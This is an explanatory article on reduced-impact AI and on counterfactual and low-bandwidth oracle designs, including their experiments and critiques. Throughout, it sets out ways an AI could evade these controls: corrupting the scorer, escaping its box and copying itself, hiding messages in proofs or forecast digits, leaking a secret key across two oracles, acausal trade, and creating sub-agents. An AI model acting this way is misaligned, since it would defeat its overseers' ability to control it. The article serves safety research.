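One reader of the original post asked why the designers should tell the first AI about the second when they could just ask for the x-coordinate. Another argued that using two coordinates is unnecessary if designers can make an AI act on a false assumption, and won't fool it if they can't. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact" is hard to define, whereas reduced impact seems easier and a false belief much easier. By combining the two, designers could avoid the hard definition. But the method works only if the AI keeps to the false assumption.

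Another comment points out a danger in the assumption. In the worlds that matter to Alice, the asteroid hits the Earth, so any harm due after that date hardly counts. Alice could start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, and sell only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid arrived. In reality the laser would work, and the investors would survive and lose their money.

In a comment on Armstrong's May 2017 link post, Vanessa Kosoy questioned the need for the two AIs. She wrote that if people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe oracle that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, she argued, the "correct" coordinate could be dangerous because it might affect the world in an unintended way. A reply said the asteroid scenario was an example of how two uncoordinated AIs can minimise impact, not a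 serious plan for dealing with asteroids. Kosoy's second point still applies to any task whose workings people don't understand.

### When the machines can see each other

The method works only if neither AI can observe the other. Suppose Alice and Bob are robots that move around and aim the laser themselves. Alice sees Bob but has to act as if Bob were off, so it needs a complicated explanation for what it sees. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, the robots' behaviour is then likely to become undefined, and they probably won't act as low-impact laser aimers.

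Armstrong examined this kind of failure in a 2015 post, *The president didn't die*. He imagined an AI that behaves well if the American president dies on a certain 1 April, and asked how to extend its good behaviour to a world in which the president lives. If the AI assumes the death regardless of the evidence, it must believe in a vast conspiracy to conceal it. The more it investigates without finding the conspiracy, the more powerful it must believe the conspiracy to be. Given evidence that no one could fake, it concludes that the laws of physics are wrong. Its behaviour might then be dangerous in the real world, even if it would be safe in the world the AI believes in.

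Daniel Dewey suggested a variation in which the AI keeps accurate models but changes this one fact just before making a prediction. If the president's death would have led to a nuclear war that destroyed Paris, the AI could walk through the intact city, see an army barracks, and start digging for its remains under imaginary rubble.

Letting the AI build other machines creates another problem. In *High impact from low impact, continued*, Armstrong identified a "critical flaw" in the asteroid method. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice cares only about the worlds with Bob off, so the penalty doesn't limit what the robot does when Bob is on. His tentative solution was to ask whether a hypothetical superintelligence could tell from Alice's output that Bob's status was important to it. If not, the robot would probably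 behave the same way whether Bob was on or off. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a related loophole in later penalties, where an agent can avoid limits on its power by creating another agent.

### Extending "low impact" and the grue problem

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice could learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", from the worlds in which Bob is off. Alice could then build a robot that applies the same concepts in every situation. The robot would have to leave out one part of what low impact means when Bob is on, because it must still aim the laser correctly. Conditioning on a successful deflection might solve that problem.

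A harder problem is that many concepts fit the worlds with Bob off. For example, "if Bob is off, nothing happens; if Bob is on, a nuclear war starts" describes low impact perfectly as long as Bob is off. This concept looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to rule out such concepts.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty about learning from experience. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald people have seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But these imply different colors for the next emerald.

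Armstrong uses a version of grue that means green at certain times and blue at others, while "bleen" means the reverse. Calling grue two concepts joined together doesn't help, because someone who started with grue and bleen could define green as grue at certain times and bleen at others, and green would then look like the artificial concept. *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* imagines a planet with several green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there glow green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up, so the planet's inhabitants find grue a natural category.

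Some readers proposed choosing the simpler concept, but one of them noted that simplicity depends on who is judging. Grue might be the simplest description for an agent with an internal lamp that regularly changed colour.

Armstrong instead looked at how people learn about a category. On Earth, people can find out an object's colour without knowing the time, but they can't find out whether it is currently grue. *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories* turns this into a formula. With D for "it is day" and Z for the category, it is:

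L = log [P(D, Z) × P(¬D, ¬Z) / (P(D, ¬Z) × P(¬D, Z))]

Z is natural, relative to D, if L stays the same whatever evidence arrives. For example, suppose grue means green by day and blue by night, and each of the four combinations of colour and time starts with a probability of 0.25. L is 0 for both green and grue. A glimpse of the object under a lamp makes green 90% likely and gives no information about the time. The two green combinations now have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two blue ones 0.05 each. For green, L is still 0. For grue, the fraction is (0.45 × 0.45) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 81, so L rises to about 4.4.

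In practice, L will vary a little even for natural categories, and Armstrong was unsure of his definition for those cases. He also warned that a powerful AI could change which evidence people find. If the AI hid objects in boxes, smashed clocks and installed bleen detectors everywhere, people might find it easier to learn that an object was bleen than that it was blue.

*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* applies the formula to the asteroid. The robot's goals can refer only to natural variables whose probabilities change by no more than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. Aiming the laser correctly cuts the chance of an asteroid strike by a factor of about 10, which is within the limit. The robot would almost never see a second robot if the other AI were off, so seeing one is outside the limit and can't affect its goals.

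A commenter objected that allowing a hundredfold increase isn't safe for something like nuclear war, whose probability could rise from 0.1% to 10%. Armstrong then suggested lowering the limit to a factor of 2, with an exemption for an announcement that the asteroid had missed. That exemption brings back the earlier method of conditioning on success. He said of the proposal, "I'm not sure the idea is sound, at least not yet."

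Armstrong later worked on the related but broader problem of how to extend a concept to situations unlike those in which an AI learned it. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about someone who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong advised ignoring such "grue and bleen" cases unless some evidence points to a reversal. This is sensible in ordinary life, but it requires deciding which evidence is relevant, and he acknowledged that people rely on human judgement for that. He thought the question of how well values extend to new situations was more experimental than theoretical.

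### What Armstrong and Levinstein left unsolved

Their paper ends with a short list of known issues. The most general is that an AI may find a loophole people have missed. Further analysis can reduce this risk.

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might alter the software that prepares its probability estimator's inputs, as well as the estimator itself. If the designers defined the penalty carelessly, a change to that software could change what the penalty measures. For example, an AI that blurred its own camera images might no longer predict any difference between a world with it and a world without it. The problem was still open in 2023, when Naiff and Goel assumed in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its own model of the world. They compared this problem to the general problem of AIs tampering with their rewards.

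The penalty may also make the AI's goal unstable. R is not a utility function, because it depends on what the AI believes as well as on what happens. Armstrong and Levinstein cite Stephen Omohundro's work for the claim that an agent will try to change any goal that isn't a utility function.

Suppose, for example, that an AI plans to make share prices rise if a coin lands heads and fall if it lands tails. Before the toss, prices have a 50% chance of rising with or without the AI, so the plan has no penalty. After the coin lands heads, the AI knows that its plan will make prices rise for certain, when the chance would otherwise be 50%, so the penalty becomes 0.5. The AI would then abandon a plan it had considered harmless. This gives it a reason, before the toss, to rewrite itself so that it will carry out the plan anyway. Armstrong intended to study what unstable goals turn into, partly because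 he hoped to express low impact as a proper utility function.

Finally, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Making each AI indifferent to the others helps when any one of them would do the whole job alone, but not when their actions matter only in combination. Alice and Bob together deflect an asteroid while ignoring each other, and two other AIs could cause a disaster in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

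## How does a counterfactual oracle work?

A counterfactual oracle needs no measure of impact, because its rewards give it nothing to gain from influencing people.

### Assuming the worst about the oracle

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) assumes that physical confinement works perfectly, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. Nobody knows how far a very intelligent machine could manipulate people through those answers. It might, for example, give such good economic advice that people come to depend on it and give in to its demands. In informal experiments, people playing a confined AI have often persuaded others to let them out.

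Armstrong assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that some argument would convince its user to release it, and that the oracle can find this argument. He also assumes that release brings the highest possible reward. He makes these assumptions instead of trying to estimate the danger. A design that is safe under them should stay safe however capable the AI becomes.

An ordinary oracle isn't safe if it can get a reward of at most 1 for accuracy and 100 for getting out, because its best answer to any question is then an argument for releasing it.

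Because persuasion is hard to model, Armstrong replaces the argument with a secret key of unknown length. The user, Alice, reads the oracle's answer, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. If Eve learns the key, the oracle gets the maximum reward. Eve can also represent the part of Alice's mind that is open to manipulation. Alice can run the answer through automatic filters before anyone reads it, but unless the filters are perfect, an intelligent enough oracle will find a message that gets past them.

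Alice could make sure that the oracle gains nothing from passing on the key, which is how the counterfactual oracle works. Or she could keep the answer too short to contain the key, as in the low-bandwidth oracle.

### One question, with and without erasure

Suppose Alice asks a counterfactual oracle for a company's profit next year. The oracle produces a number, and a low-probability random event, called the erasure, then determines whether that number leaves the box.

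Usually there is no erasure. The oracle immediately gets a reward of zero and its episode ends. Alice reads the answer only after that. The answer might contain the key, and Eve might learn it, but the oracle can no longer get any reward from that.

If the erasure happens, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system stores it and monitors a source of information that the designers chose in advance, such as the company's published accounts. When the profit is known, the system scores the oracle by comparing the profit with the stored answer, and the episode ends.

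With a 1% chance of erasure, Alice would receive about 99 of every 100 answers. The oracle can be rewarded only for the erased one. Since the oracle can't predict which answer that will be, it has a reason to answer every question as though nobody will read the reply. Armstrong (2016) called an early version the "Counterfactually Unread Agent" in *Three Oracle designs*.

In a comment on *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could answer every question with the key. Alice would eventually read it, no matter how common erasures were, and the oracle would get the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the oracle is rewarded for each episode separately and that the episode ends before Alice reads anything. An oracle that cared about later episodes could still use the reader's strategy.

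### Scoring a forecast

The oracle's reward for one question is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity Alice asks about and o is the oracle's answer. I_E equals 1 if the erasure, E, happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation of F.

A common example is the squared error with a minus sign:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)²

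Suppose a company has a 70% chance of making a profit of 10 and a 30% chance of making nothing, so its expected profit is 7. A forecast of 7 will be wrong by either 3 or 7, so its average score is −(0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49) = −21. This is the highest average any forecast can get. A forecast of 6 averages −22, and a forecast of 10 averages −30.

Some other reasonable scores lead to different answers. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), a forecaster scored on squared error does best by giving the mean, while one scored on absolute error does best by giving the median, the middle value of a distribution. If the oracle lost one point for each unit of error, its best forecast for this company would be 10, which would be off by 3 on average, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of 7. Designers therefore have to choose a score that matches the kind of answer they want.

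Armstrong gives a general formula for proper scoring rules:

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

The function g can be any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g′(o) is its slope at o. The average score is the height, at the true expectation of F, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Because this line lies below the curve everywhere except at o, the average score is highest when o is the true expectation. Choosing g(o) = o² gives −(F − o)² + F², which is the squared-error rule with an extra term, F², that makes no difference as long as the oracle can't influence F.

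### Why the best answer ignores the reader

In the derivation, E on its own is the erasure, and E in front of a bracket means "expected value".

1. Without an erasure the reward is zero, so the expected reward is P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E).
2. P(E), the probability of erasure, doesn't depend on the answer. It changes the size of the expected reward but not which answer is best.
3. If the erasure happens, nobody reads o, so o can't affect the outcome. This means that E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible o.
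4. S is a proper scoring rule, so the best answer is the expected value of F if the erasure happens: o = E(F | E).

With the squared error, the expected reward can be written out in full:

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (E(F | E) − o)²]

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable the outcome is when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle controls only the second term, which is zero when the answer equals E(F | E). Any other answer, including one that contains the key, lowers the expected reward.

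The second step also means that erasures can be very rare, because the best answer is the same whether the chance of erasure is one in two or one in a million. However, a system that learns from erased episodes has more data when erasures are common, though Alice then loses more answers.

An ordinary oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, so its predictions affect the expected outcome. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, explains that such an oracle looks for a prediction that will be correct once people know about it. Unless people understand the structure of the world very well, they can't tell in advance what that prediction might be. A counterfactual prediction is easier to interpret because it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it.

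Paul Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward, or whether a simple sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and predicts the next one, would be enough. Armstrong concluded that a predictor was enough. Whenever an erasure hides a prediction, the system adds a special mark to its record of observations. It makes each new prediction as if the mark had just appeared.

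Users can also compare the predictions made with and without the mark to estimate how much a prediction could influence its own outcome. If the two are nearly the same, reading the prediction probably makes little difference to the outcome. A large gap would be a sign that an ordinary oracle could manipulate users on that question.

### Training an oracle on 26 companies

Armstrong tested the counterfactual design on 26 fictional companies, labelled A to Z. Expected profit fell by 1 with each letter, from 23 for company A to a loss of 2 for company Z. Actual profits varied around these values with a standard deviation of 1. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and in each episode it predicted the profit of one randomly chosen company.

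If an erasure hid the prediction, the company made its usual profit. If people read the prediction, it partly fulfilled itself:

profit when read = 0.7 × unread profit + 0.6 × prediction

Suppose a company would make 6 if nobody read the prediction. If the oracle predicts 6 and people read it, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The table compares this prediction with two others for the same company.

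| Prediction | Error if unread (profit 6) | Profit if read | Error if read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A public prediction of 10.5 would be correct. A prediction p is self-consistent if p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 4.2 and p = 10.5. This figure is not in the paper. Armstrong wrote that the oracle could never predict a non-zero profit correctly if people knew the prediction, because 70% and 60% don't add up to 100%. That is true of an oracle that predicts the profit that would occur if nobody read its prediction.

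The network learned only from erased episodes, in which the correct answer is the unread profit. Training therefore moved the prediction towards 6 for a company that usually makes 6. The error on erased episodes can fall to zero if each company's profit is fixed at the start. If profits vary from one episode to the next, even the best possible forecaster would have an average squared error of 1, because it can't predict the random part.

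In episodes where the prediction was read, the error never fell below a certain minimum. A prediction of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and the network was not trained to correct the difference. For company A, a prediction of 23 would be too low by 6.9.

At the start of training, however, the error was smaller on read episodes than on erased ones. An untrained network makes more or less random predictions, and when people read a prediction, the profit moves towards it. In the table, a prediction of 0 is wrong by 6 if nobody reads it but by only 4.2 if people do.

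If a network instead learned from read episodes and changed its prediction each time to match the latest profit, its prediction would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and gradually approach 10.5. Researchers now study such forecasts, which change the outcomes they predict, as performative predictions.

### What the experiment doesn't test

The experiment confirms that a network trained on unread outcomes learns to predict unread outcomes. It doesn't show that the design prevents manipulation. The network could only produce a number, and no number would have released it or brought it a larger reward. It also couldn't plan, so it would have been harmless under any scoring system.

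*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design as supervised learning, a standard machine learning method in which a system makes a prediction, compares it with a correct answer, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. In these terms, an erasure means that the current question has become a training example. The correct answer has to come from a source that the oracle's prediction can't affect, and the oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it.

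Random selection matters because it happens after the oracle has answered. Dai quotes Christiano's argument that if a system can't tell which questions will become training examples, those questions can't differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the training examples should then behave well on the others too.

As Dai's description makes clear, the design depends on training that gives the oracle the intended goal. A more capable system might learn some other goal that produces the same predictions. The company experiment can't show how likely this is, because its network had 128 hidden neurons and nothing to gain from deception.

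### Which questions can people ask?

The question has to define F completely, because an automatic system must find F's value after an erasure. "How many units will the company report having sold by 31 December?" is precise enough, unlike "Will the new product do well?" Armstrong considered letting Alice supply some of the values herself. She would then need great discipline to enter them fairly during an erasure, without knowing the oracle's prediction.

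Alice also has to wait until an erased question is settled before she asks it again, because what she does after an erasure affects what the oracle predicts.

For a yes-or-no question, F is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value of F is then the probability of the event, so the oracle answers with a probability. It can also give conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a company will make a loss if fuel prices rise.

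Many questions can share a single erasure. The reward is the erasure indicator multiplied by the sum of the scores:

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

If the erasure happens, it hides all the answers together, so none of them can affect any of the outcomes. The oracle gets the highest total by giving the best answer to each question separately. It could therefore predict the profits of all 26 companies in one episode. The reply can be any length, because a longer reply gives the oracle no more reason to include the key.

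Alice can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. The oracle gives a value x and a probability o, and F is 1 if x turns out to be correct. Plain squared error is a poor score for this question, because the oracle could name an almost impossible outcome, give it a probability of zero, and be almost certain of a perfect score.

Armstrong avoids this by using S_g with a curve that rises with the probability. With g(o) = o², an outcome with a 50% chance has an expected score of 0.25, and one with a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.01. The oracle therefore names the most likely outcome. The extra F² term matters here because the oracle's choice of x determines F.

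A contest on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for the counterfactual design asked what people would have produced if they had done some difficult piece of work themselves. Dai won the $350 prize for this category.

For example, a team could commit to spending a year on a technical report if the oracle's answer is erased. A program would then compare the team's report with the oracle's prediction of it. With a 1% chance of erasure, the team would have to write about one report in a hundred. It would get the oracle's version of the others immediately.

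Armstrong also suggested that a counterfactual oracle could select news more impartially. He regarded existing news aggregators as weak manipulative oracles, because they choose stories that reinforce what their users already think.

The main drawback of the design is that its answers describe a world in which nobody has read them. This matters little for a question about next week's weather. But if the oracle predicts that a company will fail and the owners change their plans in response, the prediction describes only what would have happened without the warning.

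### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list Alice supplies and earns its reward from answers people read. Armstrong also called it the on-policy oracle, because its answers are about the world it expects to be in, not a rare one in which its answer is erased.

The list has to be short enough that choosing an item can't communicate the key. A choice from 32 items carries five bits of information, so it can't convey a six-bit key. Alice doesn't know how long the key is, so she has to estimate its length and keep the information in the choice well below that. She should also list only sensible answers, since most strings of characters would be useless to her.

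The reward must again be episodic. An oracle rewarded only for the present question gains nothing by revealing part of the key, because part of the key isn't enough to release it. If its reward also depended on future questions, it could reveal the key one piece at a time.

Alice expresses her question partly through how she rewards the answer. Suppose she lists five stocks and wants to know which will do best this year. She could give the oracle 1 point for naming the stock that finishes first, 0.75 for the second, and so on down to zero for the last. Or she could divide 1 by the stock's rank, which gives 1 point for first place and 0.5 for second.

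These rewards can lead to different answers. Suppose one stock is certain to finish second, while another has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of finishing last. Under the first method, naming the safe stock earns 0.75 and naming the risky one earns an average of 0.6. Under the second, naming the safe stock earns 0.5 and naming the risky one earns an average of 0.68. Alice should use the second method if she mainly cares about finding the winner.

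In this design, Alice can decide on the reward herself when she sees the result, provided the oracle can predict what she will think. The counterfactual design needs an outcome that a machine can check. Alice might have a list of a thousand research projects and ask which is most likely to succeed. Armstrong suggests funding the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. The oracle is rewarded if Alice judges its choice the better of the two, and her judgement can be entirely subjective.

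### When the answer decides the outcome

People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the oracle can still make its own predictions come true. Armstrong therefore recommends questions that are "top-answer-preserving", meaning that the answer that would be best if the oracle said nothing is also the best answer for it to give.

Suppose stock A would earn the oracle an expected reward of 0.6 if nobody heard its advice, and stock B would earn it 0.5. If a recommendation raises either stock's expected reward by 0.1, A is still the better choice. But if recommending B attracts so many buyers that its expected reward rises to 0.9, the oracle will choose B, and its answer will determine which stock does best. Armstrong uses stocks to explain the reward, but he also gives questions about them as an example of the worst kind for this oracle. Questions about past events whose results aren't yet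 known are much better.

In a second small experiment, a network had to pick the most profitable company from a list of 14. In one version, its choice had no effect on profits, and it only had to find the company that came earliest in the alphabet. In the other, profits reacted to the choice in a way that favoured even-numbered companies, so the network had to pick the earliest of those, unless the list had none or an odd-numbered company came 20 places sooner. It performed better when profits didn't react, because the rule was simpler.

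Like the experiment with 26 companies, this one tested accuracy. In the version with reactions, a network could get the full reward for naming a company that would not have done best without the network's recommendation.

### Two oracles and a hundred doors

Asking several oracles to get around the short list of answers can fail, as Armstrong shows with an example in which the key is six bits long. Alice considers an oracle safe if it has fewer than 32 possible answers, or less than five bits. But two oracles that each stay just under this limit can together reveal almost ten bits, which is more than the whole key.

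In the example, Alice faces a hundred doors, one with a prize behind it and 99 with traps. A single oracle would need a hundred possible answers, and 64 are enough to reveal a six-bit key. So she asks one oracle for the first digit of the prize door's number and another for the second. Each has only ten possible answers, so neither can reveal the key alone.

However, Alice needs both digits before she can open a door and reward either oracle. Each digit has ten possible values, enough to encode three bits, so each oracle can use its digit to reveal half of the six-bit key. Eve then has the whole key, and both oracles get the maximum reward.

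The oracles don't have to communicate to do this. If the second oracle suspects that Eve already has half of the key, it has a reason to supply the rest. The first oracle can predict this and reveal the first half.

Armstrong's solution is to finish one episode before the next oracle answers. Suppose there are ten doors, and behind the correct one are another ten doors and a sign confirming the choice. Alice asks the first oracle which door to take, goes through it, sees the sign, and gives the oracle its full reward. That oracle could earn nothing more later, so it had no reason to reveal part of the key. Alice can then safely ask about the next door. This works for any problem that people can divide into small questions whose answers they can check one at a time, but many problems can't be checked until the whole answer is known.

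## Can a counterfactual oracle still manipulate people?

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from influencing its readers if it can't tamper with the scoring, people leave an erased question alone, and it optimizes only its score on the current question. Critics have challenged each of these conditions. They have also described how a harmful message could reach people through a completely honest oracle.

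### Cheating the scorer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) claim that the design is safe as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. After an erasure, no person sees the answer, but the scorer does. The oracle could therefore still gain by corrupting the scorer, even if it has nothing to gain from persuading a person.

Suppose the oracle has to predict a company's profit and the score is the squared error with a minus sign, so the best possible score is zero. It could try to earn a good score in several ways:

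- It can forecast as well as possible and lose a little, on average, to chance.
- It can break into the scoring computer and make it record an error of zero.
- It can get out of the box and interfere with the company until the profit matches the forecast.

Honest forecasting earns the least reward, because a forecast of an uncertain profit is almost never exactly right. After an erasure, the oracle might also have a year before the result comes in. Even without that year, it needs some time to think, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle might use that time to copy itself elsewhere before the shutdown.

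One defence is to make the scorer too simple to corrupt. Dai suggested storing the oracle's answer untouched, finding the correct answer independently, and measuring the distance between the two. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is still a physical machine, which the oracle might be able to affect. Making the scorer very hard to hack is much the same problem as building a secure box. Dai asked whether the precautions at least made the risk much smaller. He later added a note to his post saying he no longer thought such cheating was impossible.

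A simple scorer also limits the kinds of answers the oracle can give, because subtraction can score a profit forecast but not an essay. In *Contest*, the 2019 thread where Armstrong invited questions for his oracles, Dai proposed asking for the best posts researchers would write on the AI Alignment Forum. A machine learning model would score the predicted posts by comparing them with the real ones. Dai warned that the oracle might write text that attacks this model, in which case the designers might need a cruder comparison.

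Giammona proposed asking the oracle for a formal proof of an important theorem. The oracle would get full marks if a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, accepted its answer. The scoring could pick a prover at random from several, which would make a fault in any one of them harder to exploit.

But a pass-or-fail score provides less protection against hidden messages. Under squared error there is one best forecast, so altering it to carry a message lowers the oracle's expected score. All valid proofs earn the same score, so an oracle has no reason to add unnecessary steps that spell out a message, but it isn't penalized if it does. Armstrong remarked in the contest thread that he could quite easily write such proofs himself.

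The random event that triggers an erasure must also be protected from the oracle. Under squared error, the oracle scores zero without an erasure and usually less than zero with one, so it would gain by preventing erasures, whereas under a rule with positive scores it would gain by causing them. The proof that the best answer doesn't depend on its effect on the reader assumes that the oracle can do neither.

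### Asking again after an erasure

When an erasure hides an answer, Alice may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that erasures hide the first and second oracles' answers. Alice wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if she reads neither answer. The first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the expected value of F if she doesn't read the first answer. If she would then ask the second oracle, that value includes the effect of her reading the second answer.

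The company from the earlier experiment shows the difference. It makes 6 if nobody reads a prediction, and 4.2 plus 60% of the prediction if people read one. The following figures are not from the paper, and assume a 1% chance of erasure each time.

| What Alice does after an erasure | First oracle's best prediction |
|---|---|
| Waits for the result | 6 |
| Asks one more oracle | 7.78 |
| Keeps asking until she gets an answer | 10.5 |

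In the second row, the second oracle predicts 6, and there is a 99% chance that people read this and the profit rises to 7.8. The average profit is 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. In the third row, every oracle predicts on the assumption that people will read the same prediction from a later oracle. The best answer is then the self-consistent 10.5 again, so repeated asking removes the benefit of the design.

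A reader asked Armstrong why the oracle couldn't just assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that this would make it describe a very improbable world in which Alice was probably very frustrated. If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasure, three erasures in a row would happen once in a billion attempts. He preferred to discourage people from asking again.

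Even if Alice follows this rule, she can't make other people do the same. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that several groups might build their own oracles, each with its own random event. When an erasure hid one group's stock market forecast, the other forecasts would remain public and move prices. Each oracle would then learn from results that the others had influenced. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random event that hid all the forecasts, but competitors might be unwilling to coordinate so closely.

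### Messages from a hostile AI

A forum user called cousin_it raised a different problem in *Contest*. His entry had Alice commit to writing a message to her past self. If an erasure hid the oracle's answer, she would wait a week and then write down whatever she most wished she had known, such as scientific results or the locations of disasters. The oracle would predict this message, so Alice could usually read it a week early.

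But suppose that a hostile AI takes over during that week in the world where nobody reads the answer. The AI could write the message in Alice's place. An accurate oracle would then predict the AI's message, and Alice would read it in a world where the takeover hadn't yet happened. The message might persuade her to build the AI immediately. The oracle would have no motive to manipulate her and would have made no mistake.

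cousin_it argued that, with enough overlapping forecasts, a message could also travel back from decades ahead. If another oracle had made a forecast the day before, it would have predicted a world where nobody read that forecast. That world might include the AI that Alice had just built, and that AI could write a message too. He entered this objection in the contest as well, and concluded that people shouldn't use counterfactual oracles that give long answers.

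Dai replied that the hostile AI would need a particular motive, because it lives in the world where the erasure happened and its message helps only in the other world. In a similar thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, someone tosses a coin, it lands tails, and he asks you for $100. He says he would have given you $10,000 for heads, but only if he had predicted that you would pay for tails. An agent that considers only the consequences from now on refuses to pay, and an AI of that kind wouldn't send the message. Dai also thought cousin_it's conclusion was too categorical, because using an oracle could still sometimes be the best option.

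Armstrong accepted that the problem was real and had no clean solution. He pointed out that the chain could only bring a hostile AI forward in time, because if none would arise in the unread world, none could write the message. He suggested limiting forecasts to a few minutes ahead, which gives an AI very little time to take over. He also suggested that everyone agree not to forecast past a certain date, so that no message can travel back across it.

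In the contest thread, cousin_it came to accept a further precaution. After an N-day forecast was erased, the operators would stop using oracles for N days and compensate their clients from "erasure insurance". No second oracle would then be running to pass a message back. This would break the chain of messages between oracles, but a hostile AI that arose within those N days could still send one message.

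Another contestant, Gurkenglas, suggested never reading a predicted message directly. The oracle would produce a hundred possible messages, and a program would answer a question about the whole set, such as how many sounded panicked. The program would add random noise to its answer so that changing one message altered the probability of any result by no more than about 1%. If hostile AIs wrote ten of the messages, they could alter that probability by only about 10%. The scheme uses differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records in a database. But it would rule out reading a predicted scientific paper, and Dai noted that it seemed to make all his entries impossible.

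A hostile AI might also bargain with the oracle. If the oracle's forecast contained a message that helped create the AI, the AI could make the forecast come true in return once it was in control. Even a forecast that is just a number could carry a message in its last digits. Suppose an honest forecast scores −1 on average. Changing it by a millionth lowers that score by only a millionth of a millionth. If the altered digits had one chance in a billion of bringing a perfect score, the expected gain would be a thousand times the loss. Rounding the forecast to a few digits would remove most of the room for a message.

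Two oracles with separate erasures could create a hostile AI even if none would otherwise arise. Each would include in its answer the design for an AI that rewards the other oracle. When an erasure hid only one answer, Alice could read the other and build the AI it described. The oracles could do this without communicating if each expected the other to reason as it did, which is known as acausal trade. Armstrong acknowledged that this possibility undermined his earlier reassurance. Building only one oracle might not prevent the problem, because that oracle might not be sure that no others existed.

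An oracle that considers only what its own answer will cause would refuse such a trade. These arguments are thought experiments, and they depend on how a very capable oracle makes decisions. They don't show that existing systems would cooperate in this way.

### What training produces

Whether an oracle would look for such opportunities depends on the goals it learned in training. If Dai is right that the design amounts to supervised learning, the trained system can still fail in the ways other trained systems do. He therefore thought the paper's description of its designs as "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading.

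One of these problems is inner alignment, which means making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its designers used to train it. Dai compared an oracle that tries to reduce its real error with one that tries to reduce the error the scorer records. They behave identically in every training episode where neither cheats, so designers can't tell them apart by their scores. Even the first might change the outcome to match its forecast if it could get out of the box. Dai concluded that designers need an oracle that acts as though it can't affect the outcome, even when it can. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure that training could produce it.

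Christiano thought that critics and defenders were both paying too much attention to incentives. In the *Contest* thread, he argued that designers need to show that training will find a system that doesn't manipulate, not just that manipulation doesn't increase the reward. Equally, training won't necessarily produce a system that cheats just because cheating would increase the reward. He replied to Turner that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer. It adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error on the examples it has seen.

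The same distinction matters for keeping an oracle episodic. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a training method that randomises the whole network after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Over a long enough period, this favours a network that arranges to succeed in future episodes, although each test measures only success in the present one. Gradient descent doesn't have this effect, because it penalises any loss of accuracy in the present episode. Christiano said that most common methods at least roughly optimise the reward for each episode. The researcher Evan Hubinger still thought that an agent with longer-term goals might emerge, because such agents may be simpler or easier to find through training.

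Random selection also provides limited protection against rare failures. It ensures that erased questions resemble the others, but only over many questions. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasure, people read an average of 999 faulty answers for every one that reaches the scorer, whether faults are common or rare. That ratio may be acceptable if the faults are small errors in profit forecasts, but a single answer that persuades someone to release the oracle could cause a disaster.

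### The price in usefulness

Rare erasures also make learning slow. If the chance of erasure is 1 in 1,000, the oracle gets one training signal per 1,000 questions on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 produce none. An oracle that needs 500 signals would need about 500,000 questions. With a 1 in 10 chance of erasure, it would need about 5,000. Alice loses about 500 answers either way, but much sooner in the second case. The oracle also can't learn from a question until the result is known, so a question about next year's profits provides no training signal until next year.

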